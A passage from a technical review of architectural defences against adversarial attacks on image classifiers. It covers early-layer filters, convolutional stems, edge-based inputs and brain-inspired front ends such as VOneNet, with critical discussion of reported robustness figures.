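Max pooling alone raised accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 45.4% and lowered clean accuracy by three points. Wide filters alone raised PGD accuracy to 45.5% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly six points. Increasing the number of filters alone raised PGD accuracy to only 29.9%. With a 2 × 2 pooling window, Suresh and colleagues got the same 55.1% under AutoAttack as with the published settings, and higher clean accuracy, at 86.7%.

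The evidence offered that the layer removes noise is the peak brightness of the image divided by the typical error in the features after the first residual block, which rose from 22.7 to 89.9. Unlike the perturbation-to-signal ratio, this measure depends on the scale of the features, so a layer that merely shrank every feature to a quarter of its size would have raised it about as much.

On CIFAR-10, the improvement under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 43 points for ResNet20, 20 for EfficientNet-B0 and 17 for VGG16, but it was only four points for a ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison with adversarial training is not very informative, because the paper's adversarially trained ResNet20, which came from earlier work, was a weak baseline. It scored 36.5% under AutoAttack at 1/255, while the larger ResNet that Bakiskan and colleagues trained scored 48.4% under PGD at 8/255.

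On the full ImageNet, the new layer gave no useful robustness by itself. With single-step adversarial training, a ResNet50 with the layer reached 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.3% for an earlier adversarially trained ResNet50. The test again appears to have used an epsilon of 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet.

### Smoother filters and low-pass downsampling

A less drastic approach is to discourage fine patterns throughout the network. In 2023, Jovita Lukasik and colleagues did this by penalising filters during training if they respond to high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. In 2022, Julia Grabinski and colleagues introduced a pooling layer for downsampling that converts each feature map into waves of different frequencies, discards those too fine for the smaller grid, and converts the rest back. This prevents aliasing, but the sharp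 cut-off leaves ripples around edges. Grabinski and Keuper's 2023 version reduces the ripples by making the cut-off gradual.

Suresh and colleagues list results for both methods on a naturally trained ResNet20, at epsilon 1/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Design | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.3% | 27.0% | 12.4% |
| Low-pass downsampling | 91.5% | 30.3% | 8.5% |
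| Penalty on high-frequency filters | 90.5% | 44.4% | 29.1% |
| Wide filters and max pooling | 83.1% | 60.0% | 55.1% |

Low-pass downsampling did not improve robustness under AutoAttack, although the difference from the original network may mean little because the figures come from separate training runs. The penalty on high-frequency filters raised accuracy under attack by 17 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Preventing aliasing stops attackers from exploiting it, but a perturbation made of coarse patterns still passes through a low-pass filter almost unchanged. Grabinski and colleagues presented their downsampling layer mainly as a remedy for catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training.

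Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, leave the network's own layers alone and process the image first. They add Gaussian noise to every pixel, then apply a bilateral filter many times. This filter replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of the pixels q around it:

new value at p = Σ w(p, q) · I(q) / Σ w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖²/2σ_s²) · exp(−(I(p) − I(q))²/2σ_r²)

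The first factor gives more weight to nearby pixels, and the second gives more weight to pixels of similar brightness. With σ_r = 0.1, a neighbour that differs in brightness by 0.02 keeps 98% of its weight, but one that differs by 0.6, across an edge, keeps almost none. The filter therefore smooths fur or grass without blurring the outline of a dog.

They first tested this on a naturally trained EfficientNet-B0, at an epsilon close to 8/255:

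| Processing | Clean accuracy | PGD-type attack | Attack that averages over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filter alone gave almost no protection, but it added 7 to 11 points when combined with noise. Attacking with gradients averaged over several noise draws halved the apparent robustness of both noisy versions, so much of their protection against the first attack came from misleading gradients.

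The results with adversarial training are more impressive. The processing raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 64.4% to 73.1%, or to 70.9% when the attack averaged over the noise. Clean accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.5%.

Stalder and colleagues' largest network scored 74.3% under the standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for a bigger network from Bartoldson and colleagues. It lost that lead under the averaging version, where it scored 73.0%. Its remaining advantage is that it trained for about a third as long and used a tenth as much synthetic data.

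They also wrote an attack against their own defence, which computes perturbations on a version with the filter but without the noise. As in the other tests, the processing improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the usual epsilon. But its large advantage against bigger perturbations mostly disappeared, and they suspect that the bilateral filter had been masking gradients at those sizes. Outside attacks have sharply reduced the scores of other noisy defences, such as "Ensemble everything everywhere", so the gain of five or six points needs an independent test.

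### Trainable Gabor filters

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, restricted the shape of the first filters instead of their size. Their layer can learn only Gabor functions rather than any pattern of weights. Training adjusts each function's width, elongation, stripe spacing, phase and strength, and the layer uses every function at several evenly spaced orientations. It applies the filters to each colour channel separately, sets negative responses to zero, and mixes the results with a 1 × 1 convolution. Pérez and colleagues replaced one layer with a Gabor layer in most networks, and three in VGG16.

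Because a formula generates the filters, its parameters also give a bound on how much a filter can amplify an error. Pérez and colleagues write the Gaussian part as exp(−σ²(x′² + γ²y′²)), so here a larger σ means a narrower filter. For a 5 × 5 filter that lines up with the pixel grid and has γ = 1, their bound is

L = (1 + 4 · exp(−σ²))²

The bound falls from 16.9 at σ = 0.5 to about 1.2 at σ = 2, so the training loss includes a reward for large σ. In the limit of large σ, each filter becomes a single point that ignores its neighbours, much like the single-pixel filters that Gavrikov and Keuper later found in adversarially trained networks. However, the bound does not account for the filter's strength or the 1 × 1 convolution, either of which can amplify the error again.

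On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, Gabor layers raised VGG16's accuracy under PGD from 23.6% to 30.1%, and the reward for large σ raised it to 30.7%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point with the Gabor layers. Although PGD ran for 200 steps with ten random restarts, the 23.6% baseline is suspect, because a naturally trained network should score close to zero at this epsilon. In the same set of tests, an ordinary AlexNet on CIFAR-100 scored 4.8% at 8/255 and 5.4% at 16/255. An effective attack cannot get worse when its limit doubles, because every perturbation it could use before is still available. PGD was evidently failing on some images, perhaps because the networks were so confident that the loss rounded to zero.

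The WideResNet on CIFAR-100 behaved more normally. At 2/255, its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 8.1% with Gabor layers and to 9.3% with the reward as well. At 8/255, it rose only from 2.4% to 3.1%. With adversarial training, regularised Gabor layers raised VGG16's accuracy from 42.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.5% to 19.4% on CIFAR-100. These gains are modest, and each comes from a single training run.

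A more recent method, *DeepDefense* (2025), leaves the first layer's filters free but adds a training penalty that aligns the gradients an attacker would follow with the network's internal features. Under most of the attacks tried on CIFAR-10, applying the penalty to the first layer alone came within about one to three points of applying it to several layers, which suggests that the first layer is an efficient place to intervene. But the first-layer version also beat a network trained on PGD images, which is unusual for a defence without adversarial training, and a penalty that reshapes gradients can easily make attacks that rely on them fail even when the network is still vulnerable.

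### Convolutional stems under adversarial training

The stem of a modern network turns pixels into the first grid of features. In a vision transformer, it is normally the patch embedding. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the patch embedding with four convolutions that each halve the width and height. The output is still a 14 × 14 grid, but neighbouring units now share pixels. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that starts with 4 × 4 patches, they used two 3 × 3 convolutions with a stride of two.

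They trained every network against per-pixel perturbations of 4/255. They then tested it with AutoAttack under that limit and under two limits on the total size of the perturbation, which training had not covered:

| Network and stem | Clean accuracy | Per-pixel limit, 4/255 | ℓ2 limit of 2 | ℓ1 limit of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, patches | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutions | 72.5% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
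| ConvNeXt-T, patches | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutions | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

The new stem helped most against the unfamiliar perturbations, by roughly 10 to 13 points, and also improved clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues do not know why robustness carries over so much better. Part of the difference could come from extra training, since no pre-trained networks with the new stem existed and they gave theirs another 100 passes of natural training. A simpler comparison avoids this problem by starting all networks from random weights. In that comparison, ConvNeXt-T gained only half a point under the per-pixel limit, but 11 points under the ℓ2 limit and 10 under the ℓ1 limit.

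The benefit was less consistent in larger networks. After 50 passes of adversarial training, the new stem raised a ViT-B's accuracy under the per-pixel limit from 50.0% to 52.6% but lowered its accuracy under the ℓ1 limit from 33.1% to 31.2%. A ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under the per-pixel limit stayed at 54.4% with the new stem. Longer training with a stronger attack raised this to 56.3%, a leading result in 2023. A year later, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% with a much larger network and dataset, which suggests that scale can matter far more than the stem.

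In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the stem of ResNet-50 in a similar way. The standard stem halves the image's resolution twice, first in a 7 × 7 convolution and then in max pooling. They removed the pooling and moved the second halving into the first main block. After single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.6% to 33.1%, and clean accuracy rose by one percentage point.

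With 4 × 4 filters, a stride of four, which gives separate patches, scored 31.7%. Overlapping the patches with strides of three, two and one raised this to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2%. Smaller strides also give the next layer more positions, so overlap may not be the only reason for the improvement. Increasing the number of filters from 64 to 96, which adds little computation, improved the standard ResNet-50 by 1.5 points.

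Two differences may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Suresh and colleagues, whose layer depends on the max pooling that Peng and colleagues removed. First, the pooling in ResNet-50 shrinks the feature map, while the pooling in the wide-filter layer usually keeps it at full size. Second, the networks were trained differently. A naturally trained network may benefit when its first layer discards fine detail that an attacker could exploit. An adversarially trained network can learn which detail to ignore, so it may benefit more from a stem that preserves more of the image.

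### Classifiers that see only edges

An edge map is a much more severe filter than any of these layers. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, built a system called EdgeNetRob, which runs an edge detector on the photograph and trains an ordinary classifier on the result. The hope was that edges would survive small perturbations. They attacked the detector and the classifier together, on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, at epsilon 25/255:

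| Edge detector | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCF, a neural detector | 90.2% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Canny | 88.3% | 54.1% | 40.0% |
| Robust Canny | 87.0% | 78.5% | 76.8% |

Sun and colleagues ran the real Canny edge detector in the forward pass of each attack step and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass, so that the detector's thresholds would not block the gradients.

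The Robust Canny edge detector adds one step to Canny's procedure. After computing the edge strengths, it sets every strength below a level α to zero, then thins the edges and applies the usual two thresholds. It also uses heavier blurring and higher thresholds than the original.

Suppose a detector measures edge strength as half the brightness difference between a pixel's two neighbours, without blurring, and discards values below a threshold α of 10. At epsilon 8/255, an attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels. That is too little to create an edge in a perfectly flat area, but it can remove an edge of strength 15 by lowering it to 7, or turn a faint texture of strength 5 into an edge by raising it to 13. The threshold also removes every edge weaker than 10 from clean images. The mask therefore protects smooth backgrounds much better than it protects textured objects.

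Most of the genuine improvement probably comes from the heavier blurring and stricter thresholds rather than the extra masking step. In a simple implementation, a pixel below α never suppresses a neighbour above α, so the mask has the same effect as raising Canny's low threshold to α. If the low threshold is already higher, the mask leaves the edge map unchanged and affects only the gradients available to the attack.

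On more complicated photographs, Robust Canny discards too much. A CIFAR-10 classifier that used its edges had a clean accuracy of 67.9% and a robust accuracy of 36.3%. Edges from a small three-layer network gave 87.1% and 0.8%. Sun and colleagues compromised by giving the classifier both, and used the same combination for ImageNet. They compared the results with adversarial training under 40-step PGD:

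| Dataset and epsilon | Undefended, clean | Adversarial training, clean / attacked | EdgeNetRob, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, 25/255 | 92.9% | 87.0% / 72.6% | 87.0% / 76.8% |
| CelebA (faces), 8/255 | 98.3% | 92.8% / 81.3% | 94.5% / 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.9% | 76.5% / 44.2% | 79.2% / 33.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.4% | 55.5% / 30.2% | 64.1% / 22.7% |

Edge maps worked about as well as adversarial training on images of clothing and faces, which have clear outlines. They did worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the reported accuracies under attack for these two sets are probably too high. Increasing the attack from 10 to 40 steps lowered EdgeNetRob's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.3% to 33.1%, while the adversarially trained network lost less than two points. Because EdgeNetRob's accuracy was still falling so quickly, more steps would likely lower it further. Sun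 and colleagues also ran an attack that does not need gradients, and EdgeNetRob withstood it better than the adversarially trained network. But hard thresholds also hamper such attacks, because most small trial changes leave the edge map unchanged.

A second system, EdgeGANRob, adds colour and texture back to the edge maps to recover the lost accuracy. It uses a generative network trained to turn edge maps into realistic pictures, then fine-tuned together with the classifier. The added detail is a guess based on the edges, so it contains no new information about the original photograph, though it may put the edges in a form that suits the classifier better. On CelebA, clean accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.9% and robust accuracy from 82.8% to 84.6%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by three points and robust accuracy rose by four. On Tiny ImageNet, both fell.

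On images with common corruptions, EdgeNetRob, which uses edge maps, raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 27.4% to 22.6% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Edges alongside ordinary features

A classifier that receives edges in addition to the photograph gives up less information. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Detectors Can Make Deep Convolutional Neural Networks More Robust*, attached a small edge branch to VGG16 and ResNet34. It uses 3 × 3 filters for horizontal, vertical and two diagonal directions. Training can adjust the weights, but those on one side of each filter must stay positive or zero, those on the other side negative or zero, and those in the middle exactly zero. After two or three such layers, a threshold turns every value into 0 or 1:

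output = 1 if value ≥ t · (largest value in the map), otherwise 0

where t is 0.6 or 0.8. The final classification layers receive this binary map together with the network's usual features.

Tying the threshold to the largest value lets an attacker switch off other pixels without changing them. If the largest value is 10 and t is 0.8, the threshold is 8. Raising the largest value to 11 moves the threshold to 8.8, which switches off every pixel between 8 and 8.8.

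The threshold has no useful gradient, so Ding and colleagues trained the branch with a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard threshold in the forward pass but ignores it when passing the gradient back. Under FGSM, VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.2% when the attack used the straight-through gradient, 44.9% when it used a smooth S-shaped curve, and 44.4% when it set the threshold's gradient to zero. They used the zero gradient in the attacks in their main tests.

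Setting the gradient to zero was the strongest of the three options, but it makes the attack ignore the edge branch and target only the ordinary features. The tests therefore never measured how well the edge branch withstands a direct attack. The smooth curve should have tested this, but the formula in the paper, 1/(1 + exp(x − x₀)), falls as x rises, while the real threshold's output rises. If the program used this formula, the attack pushed the edge features in the wrong direction.

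Even under this incomplete attack, the gains against PGD were small. At epsilon 8/255, the branch raised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.6% to 45.6% under FGSM, but only from 1.9% to 8.1% under eight steps of PGD. ResNet34's accuracy under PGD rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. These figures are the best of five runs. Ding and colleagues also report that the branch improved adversarially trained networks under PGD, so the two defences can work together.

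### The cost in clean accuracy

How much accuracy these designs lose depends largely on whether developers combine them with adversarial training. The table gives each design's effect, in percentage points, compared with a network trained in broadly the same way but without the design. The attacks differ in strength, so the last column can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design and network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
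|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural training** | | | |
| Wide filters and pooling, ResNet20 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | −8.2 | +42.7 |
| Gabor layers, VGG16 | PGD, 8/255 | −0.7 | +6.5 |
| Noise and bilateral filter, EfficientNet-B0 | Averaging over noise, about 8/255 | −6.6 | +18.7 |
| EdgeNetRob, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | −12.7 | +33.1 |
| Edge branch, VGG16 | PGD, 8/255 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| **Adversarial training** | | | |
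| Convolutional stem, ViT-S | AutoAttack, 4/255 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| Later downsampling, ResNet-50 | PGD, 4/255 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Noise and bilateral filter, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack with averaging, 8/255 | +0.4 | +6.5 |

With natural training, the designs that lost the least clean accuracy also gained the least robustness, and the two with the smallest losses have the least convincing tests. Wide filters, noise and edge maps all achieved their larger gains by discarding part of the image. In the three adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy rose. For the two stems, this is because overlapping filters and later downsampling preserve more detail for later layers. The noise and bilateral filter remove detail, yet they did not lower clean accuracy in the WideResNet-28-10. An adversarially trained network may already have stopped relying on that detail.

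## Front ends modelled on the retina and visual cortex

People can recognise objects in adversarial images that fool a network, so some researchers have given networks a front end that copies the first stages of primate vision more closely than trained filters do. The best-known design, the VOneNet, withstands very small perturbations much better than the network it modifies. Most of this protection depends on random noise inside the front end, and almost none of the protection remains at a perturbation size of 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet.

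### Predicting V1 and resisting attacks

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well each of 30 networks trained on ImageNet, three of them adversarially, could predict the recorded responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques to 450 images of textures and noise. For each neuron, they fitted a weighted combination of the network's units to most of the responses and then used it to predict the rest.

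Across 30 networks, those that predicted V1 responses better were more accurate under PGD attack, with a correlation of 0.85. The attacks were run under three limits: a change of 1/1020 per pixel value, an ℓ2 norm of 0.15 and an ℓ1 norm of 40. The adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. It was 0.82 for all 30 networks when the perturbations were four times as large.

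A perturbation limit of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The correlation also has several possible causes. For example, adversarial training might produce V1-like features as a by-product, or some architectures might be better at both tasks. To test whether similarity to V1 improves robustness, Dapello and colleagues built a model of V1 into a network.

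### The VOneBlock

Their VOneBlock replaces the first convolution of a ResNet50 and the batch normalisation, ReLU and max pooling that follow it. It works in four steps:

1. It applies 512 Gabor filters of 25 × 25 pixels, each to a single colour channel, with a stride of four. The filters' orientations, stripe spacings and shapes are random draws from distributions that physiologists measured in V1.
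2. Half the channels act as simple cells and set negative responses to zero. The other half act as complex cells, which combine two filters whose phases differ by 90 degrees: √((q₀² + q₉₀²)/2).
3. It rescales the responses so that their average is 0.324 spikes, the average for a V1 neuron in 25 milliseconds, and adds noise to each response R:

   R_noisy = R + √R · z

   where z is a new draw from a standard bell curve. The variance of the noise equals the response, as is roughly true of spike counts in V1.
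4. It reverses the rescaling, and a trained 1 × 1 convolution reduces the 512 maps to the 64 that the rest of the ResNet50 expects.

The filters never change, and the rest of the network trains on clean images in the usual way. The noise stays on during both training and testing.

A unit with the average response of 0.324 has noise with a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is much larger than the effect of an attack that shifts this one unit by 0.05. But the block outputs about 1.6 million values, and later layers combine many of them. If the attacker shifts 1,000 such units by 0.05 in the same direction, their average also shifts by 0.05, while the noise in the average is only about 0.018. This noise should therefore protect a network up to a certain perturbation size and fail quickly beyond it, because a larger perturbation increases the shift much more than the noise.

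### Accuracy under attack

Noise also makes individual gradients unreliable, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each of the 64 steps of PGD. These are the accuracies of the VOneNet built from a ResNet50:

| Perturbation limit | One gradient per step | Ten gradients averaged | Block without noise, averaged attack as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, 1/1020 | 63.4% | 61.9% | 29.7% |
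| Per pixel, 1/255 | 36.4% | 30.3% | 1.1% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 65.2% | 65.3% | 43.7% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 45.3% | 44.3% | 4.2% |
| ℓ1, 40 | 64.4% | 64.2% | 40.5% |
| ℓ1, 160 | 42.2% | 40.4% | 3.9% |
| Average | 52.8% | 51.1% | 20.5% |

The last column is derived from the published differences between the standard VOneNet and a version trained and tested without noise. An ordinary ResNet50 averaged 16.4% accuracy under the same six attacks. On clean images, the standard VOneNet scored 71.7% and the ResNet50 scored 75.6%.

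Averaging the gradients lowered the defence's accuracy by six points at 1/255 and by less elsewhere. On a further 500-image test at 1/255, a better step size and 128 gradients per step lowered accuracy from about 29% to 26%. Running up to 1,000 steps changed it by only another half a point. The result therefore holds up against a serious attempt to average out the noise, unlike the much higher scores of the multi-resolution ensemble. However, AutoAttack often finds adversarial images that PGD misses, as it did with the wide-filter layer of Suresh and colleagues, so the VOneNet's true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

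An adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 52.3% in the same comparison, barely more than the VOneNet, and scored only 62.4% on clean images. But it had been trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, and the per-pixel limits in this comparison never exceeded 1/255. In a later test at 4/255, a slightly modified VOneNet had an accuracy of 1.2%.

### What each part contributes

Dapello and colleagues also trained versions of the network with one part of the block removed or changed. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

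| Change to the block | Attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No filters for fine stripes | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No filters for coarse stripes | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Filter properties drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

Removing the noise reduced adversarial robustness almost seven times as much as any other change. Without the noise, the network still had the filters and the two cell types but was only four points more robust than an ordinary ResNet50.

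Dapello and colleagues also added the same kind of noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, which gained less than half as much as the VOneNet on attacks and corruptions combined. One possible reason is that training can change ordinary filters, whereas the VOneNet's are fixed. If training makes the filters respond four times as strongly, noise of this type only doubles, so the signal stands out more clearly and the protection weakens.

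Training with noise evidently led the later layers of a VOneNet to use features that are harder to attack. The network kept more than half of its gain when Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. With the noise off, they could also use a boundary attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. This attack gave nearly the same accuracies as PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain this part of the gain.

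These experiments weaken the argument that similarity to V1 causes robustness. The VOneBlock predicts V1 activity about equally well with and without noise, but the network's accuracy under perturbations of size 1/255 is 30% with noise and 1% without it. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and consider the relationship between V1 predictivity and robustness far from resolved.

### How the noise protects later layers

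Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) followed up with *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, which compared the features of VOneNets with those of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each of 100 images, they made 50 perturbed copies within the same epsilon and measured the width of the cloud of features at each layer. At an epsilon of 8/255, the cloud stayed about equally wide throughout the adversarially trained network but grew wider in both the VOneNet and the ordinary ResNet50.

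Noise in the V1 front end makes the same photograph produce slightly different features each time, and later layers learn to label all of them correctly. This does not stop errors from growing, but a small perturbation only moves the features to values that the noise could have produced anyway. Training offers no protection against larger perturbations, which move the features outside that range.

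The exact form of the noise seems unimportant. When the same study used Gaussian noise of equal strength in every unit instead of noise that grows with the response, the network's performance stayed about the same on both clean and attacked images. Noise also helped a speech-recognition network that begins with a model of the ear. An intermediate amount worked best, and noise still helped somewhat when present only during training.

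*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* gives another reason to doubt that a V1-like first stage makes the whole network more like the brain. It measures how sharply the path traced by a network's features bends from one video frame to the next. Biological vision is thought to straighten these paths. In most of the biologically inspired models tested, the paths became steadily straighter with depth, but in a VOneNet they became more curved again in the later layers. Adversarial training did straighten the paths, although it has no obvious counterpart in the brain.

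### Variants of V1 and common corruptions

The original VOneBlock raised accuracy on common corruptions only slightly, from 38.8% to 40.0%. Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, noticed that different versions of the block helped with different kinds of corruption. They trained eight VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet, including versions with no noise, only simple cells, or only filters for fine stripes. None beat an ordinary ResNet18 on all four categories of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital).

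Averaging the class scores of all eight VOneNet variants gave an accuracy on corrupted images 38% higher than the ResNet18's in relative terms, with no loss on clean images. Part of any such gain comes from combining eight networks, but ensembles of eight VOneNets of the same design or eight ResNet18s, trained from different random starting weights, did worse. Baidya and colleagues then trained a single noise-free VOneNet to imitate the ensemble, and this network kept a relative gain of 13%. The same procedure hardly improved a VOneNet with noise.

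In Baidya and colleagues' experiments, complex cells made the network more vulnerable to corruptions, although they had made the original VOneNet more robust to attacks. The original study found a similar trade-off with noise. Removing the noise slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images but drastically reduced accuracy under attack. Baidya and colleagues' main results include no attacks, so they don't show whether the ensemble would resist them.

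*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) makes a strong claim in its title, but it too concerns common corruptions. It compares two trained versions of a VOneNet without noise. In one, the filter properties were sampled from distributions measured in monkeys. In the other, each property was sampled uniformly and independently from the same range. On corrupted images, the first was 7.85% more accurate than a ResNet18 in relative terms. The second was 8.72% less accurate than the first, slightly below the ResNet18.

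The difference seems to come from filters that combine very fine stripes with a very small receptive field. Real V1 has few such neurons, but uniform sampling produces many, and their strong responses give them a large influence on the next layer. The monkey distribution was better for all 15 types of corruption. However, the original study had found no benefit from it under attack. Uniform sampling changed average accuracy by 0.4 points, well within the variation between training runs, and if anything it helped at 1/255.

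### Adding the retina

Piper and colleagues (2024) also modelled the stages before V1 (the retina and the lateral geniculate body) with fixed filters based on differences of Gaussians. In tests on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, without adversarial attacks, the retina block alone gave a ResNet18 a relative improvement of about 12%. Combining the retina and V1 blocks, a design called EVNet, raised the improvement to about 18%. With a VGG16, the gains were 13.7% for the retina block, 2.8% for the V1 block and 20.7% for both together.

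The first attack results came a year later in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025), which moved to ResNet50 and the full ImageNet. The new block subtracts the image's average brightness and divides by it, applies the difference-of-Gaussians filters, divides each response by the local contrast, and then adds noise. One pathway imitates P cells, which carry colour and fine detail, and another imitates M cells, which respond to brightness. Piper and colleagues tuned the block to match six properties of cells in the monkey's geniculate body, including the size of the receptive field's centre and surround.

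They attacked all networks with 64 steps of PGD, again averaging ten gradients for those with noise:

| Test | ResNet50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| Per pixel, 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Per pixel, 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| Per pixel, 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Per pixel, 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2, 0.6 | 1.8% | 42.3% | 48.0% |
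| ℓ1, 160 | 1.7% | 37.3% | 44.5% |

The extra stage adds eight points at 1/255, but neither design is useful at 4/255. Piper and colleagues rank the EVNet above an adversarially trained ResNet50 on a combined score for attacks, corruptions and changes of style, although the adversarially trained network averaged higher on attacks alone (31.3% against 28.3%).

Removing parts of the EVNet again suggested that noise contributes to its robustness. Under a smaller set of weak attacks, the complete network averaged 53.8%. Without the retina block's noise, the average fell to 48.5%, even though Piper and colleagues strengthened the V1 noise to compensate. Removing contrast normalisation or the M cells made almost no difference. Removing the P cells lowered the average by seven points, but it also lowered performance on clean images by ten points, so the network had probably just lost useful information.

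The V1 block was nearly unnecessary. An EVNet without it averaged 51.8%, slightly more than the 50.5% of a VOneNet, which has the V1 block but no retina. The retina's fixed filters, which have round receptive fields, therefore gave about the same protection as the V1 block's striped ones when noise was added after them.

### Competition, inhibition and foveated blur

Other front ends copy a single mechanism instead of a whole stage. Michael Teti and colleagues introduced LCANets in 2022, which replace the first convolution with sparse coding. Each unit i has an internal state u_i that changes according to

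τ · du_i/dt = b_i − u_i − Σ_{j≠i} G_ij · a_j

where b_i measures how well the image matches the unit's pattern, G_ij is the overlap between two patterns, and a_j is the output of unit j, which is zero unless u_j exceeds a threshold. The constant τ sets the speed. Active units therefore suppress others with similar patterns.

Suppose two patterns have an overlap of 0.8 and the image is an exact copy of the first. The matches are 1 and 0.8, so an ordinary convolution would activate both units strongly. Here the first unit settles at 1 and reduces the second to 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. Only the unit for the matching pattern stays active, which should help when random noise produces many weak, partial matches.

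An attacker can exploit the competition between features in a sparse layer by strengthening a rival feature until it suppresses the right one. Teti and colleagues found that LCANets, which use such a layer, were more accurate than ordinary networks on corrupted images but not very robust to white-box attacks that took the competition into account. The sparse layer was more useful combined with adversarial training than alone.

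Push-pull inhibition imitates V1 neurons that an edge of one polarity excites and an edge of the opposite polarity inhibits. If x is a filter's response, the simplest version is

max(x, 0) − α · max(−x, 0)

With α = 1 this equals x, as Piper and colleagues point out, so it adds nothing to a plain linear filter. Nicola Strisciuglio and colleagues made the mechanism useful in 2020 by giving the inhibitory filter a wider version of the same pattern. Noise tends to excite both filters, so part of its effect cancels, while a clean edge of the right polarity excites only one. Their tests, like most later ones, used corrupted images. An attacker who knows both filters can choose changes that excite one without the other, so cancelling random noise is little evidence of adversarial robustness.

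The human eye sees sharply only near the point of fixation. R-Blur, which Muhammad Shah and colleagues introduced in 2023, imitates this by making an image blurrier and less colourful with distance from a chosen point. They report up to 25% higher accuracy on perturbed images than networks trained on the original images. R-Blur also adds Gaussian noise before the blur, and the noise may matter more than the blur, as it did than the filter in the noise-and-filter defence of Stalder and colleagues.

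### Training that imitates infant vision

Infants see blurred, low-contrast images with weak colours, while networks train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) used decades of measurements to build a training schedule that follows human vision from birth to age 25. In the main version, each pass through the training data represents two months of life. Early images are heavily blurred and have faint colours, and a filter removes patterns whose contrast is too low for an infant to see. These limits gradually relax. The finished network receives ordinary sharp images, so an attacker has no front end to bypass.

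The main effect was on shape bias, which Lu and colleagues measured with pictures such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96. A ResNet50 trained on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, scored 0.34. Training with the infant schedule raised its score to 0.70 and its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 63.0% to 65.0%. A stronger version of the schedule raised the score to 0.90.

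The development of contrast sensitivity had a much larger effect than blur. Networks that experienced only the development of sharpness scored 0.41, and adding the development of colour raised this to 0.44, while networks trained with the development of contrast sensitivity reached 0.73. The order of the stages also mattered, since shuffling them weakened the preference for shape.

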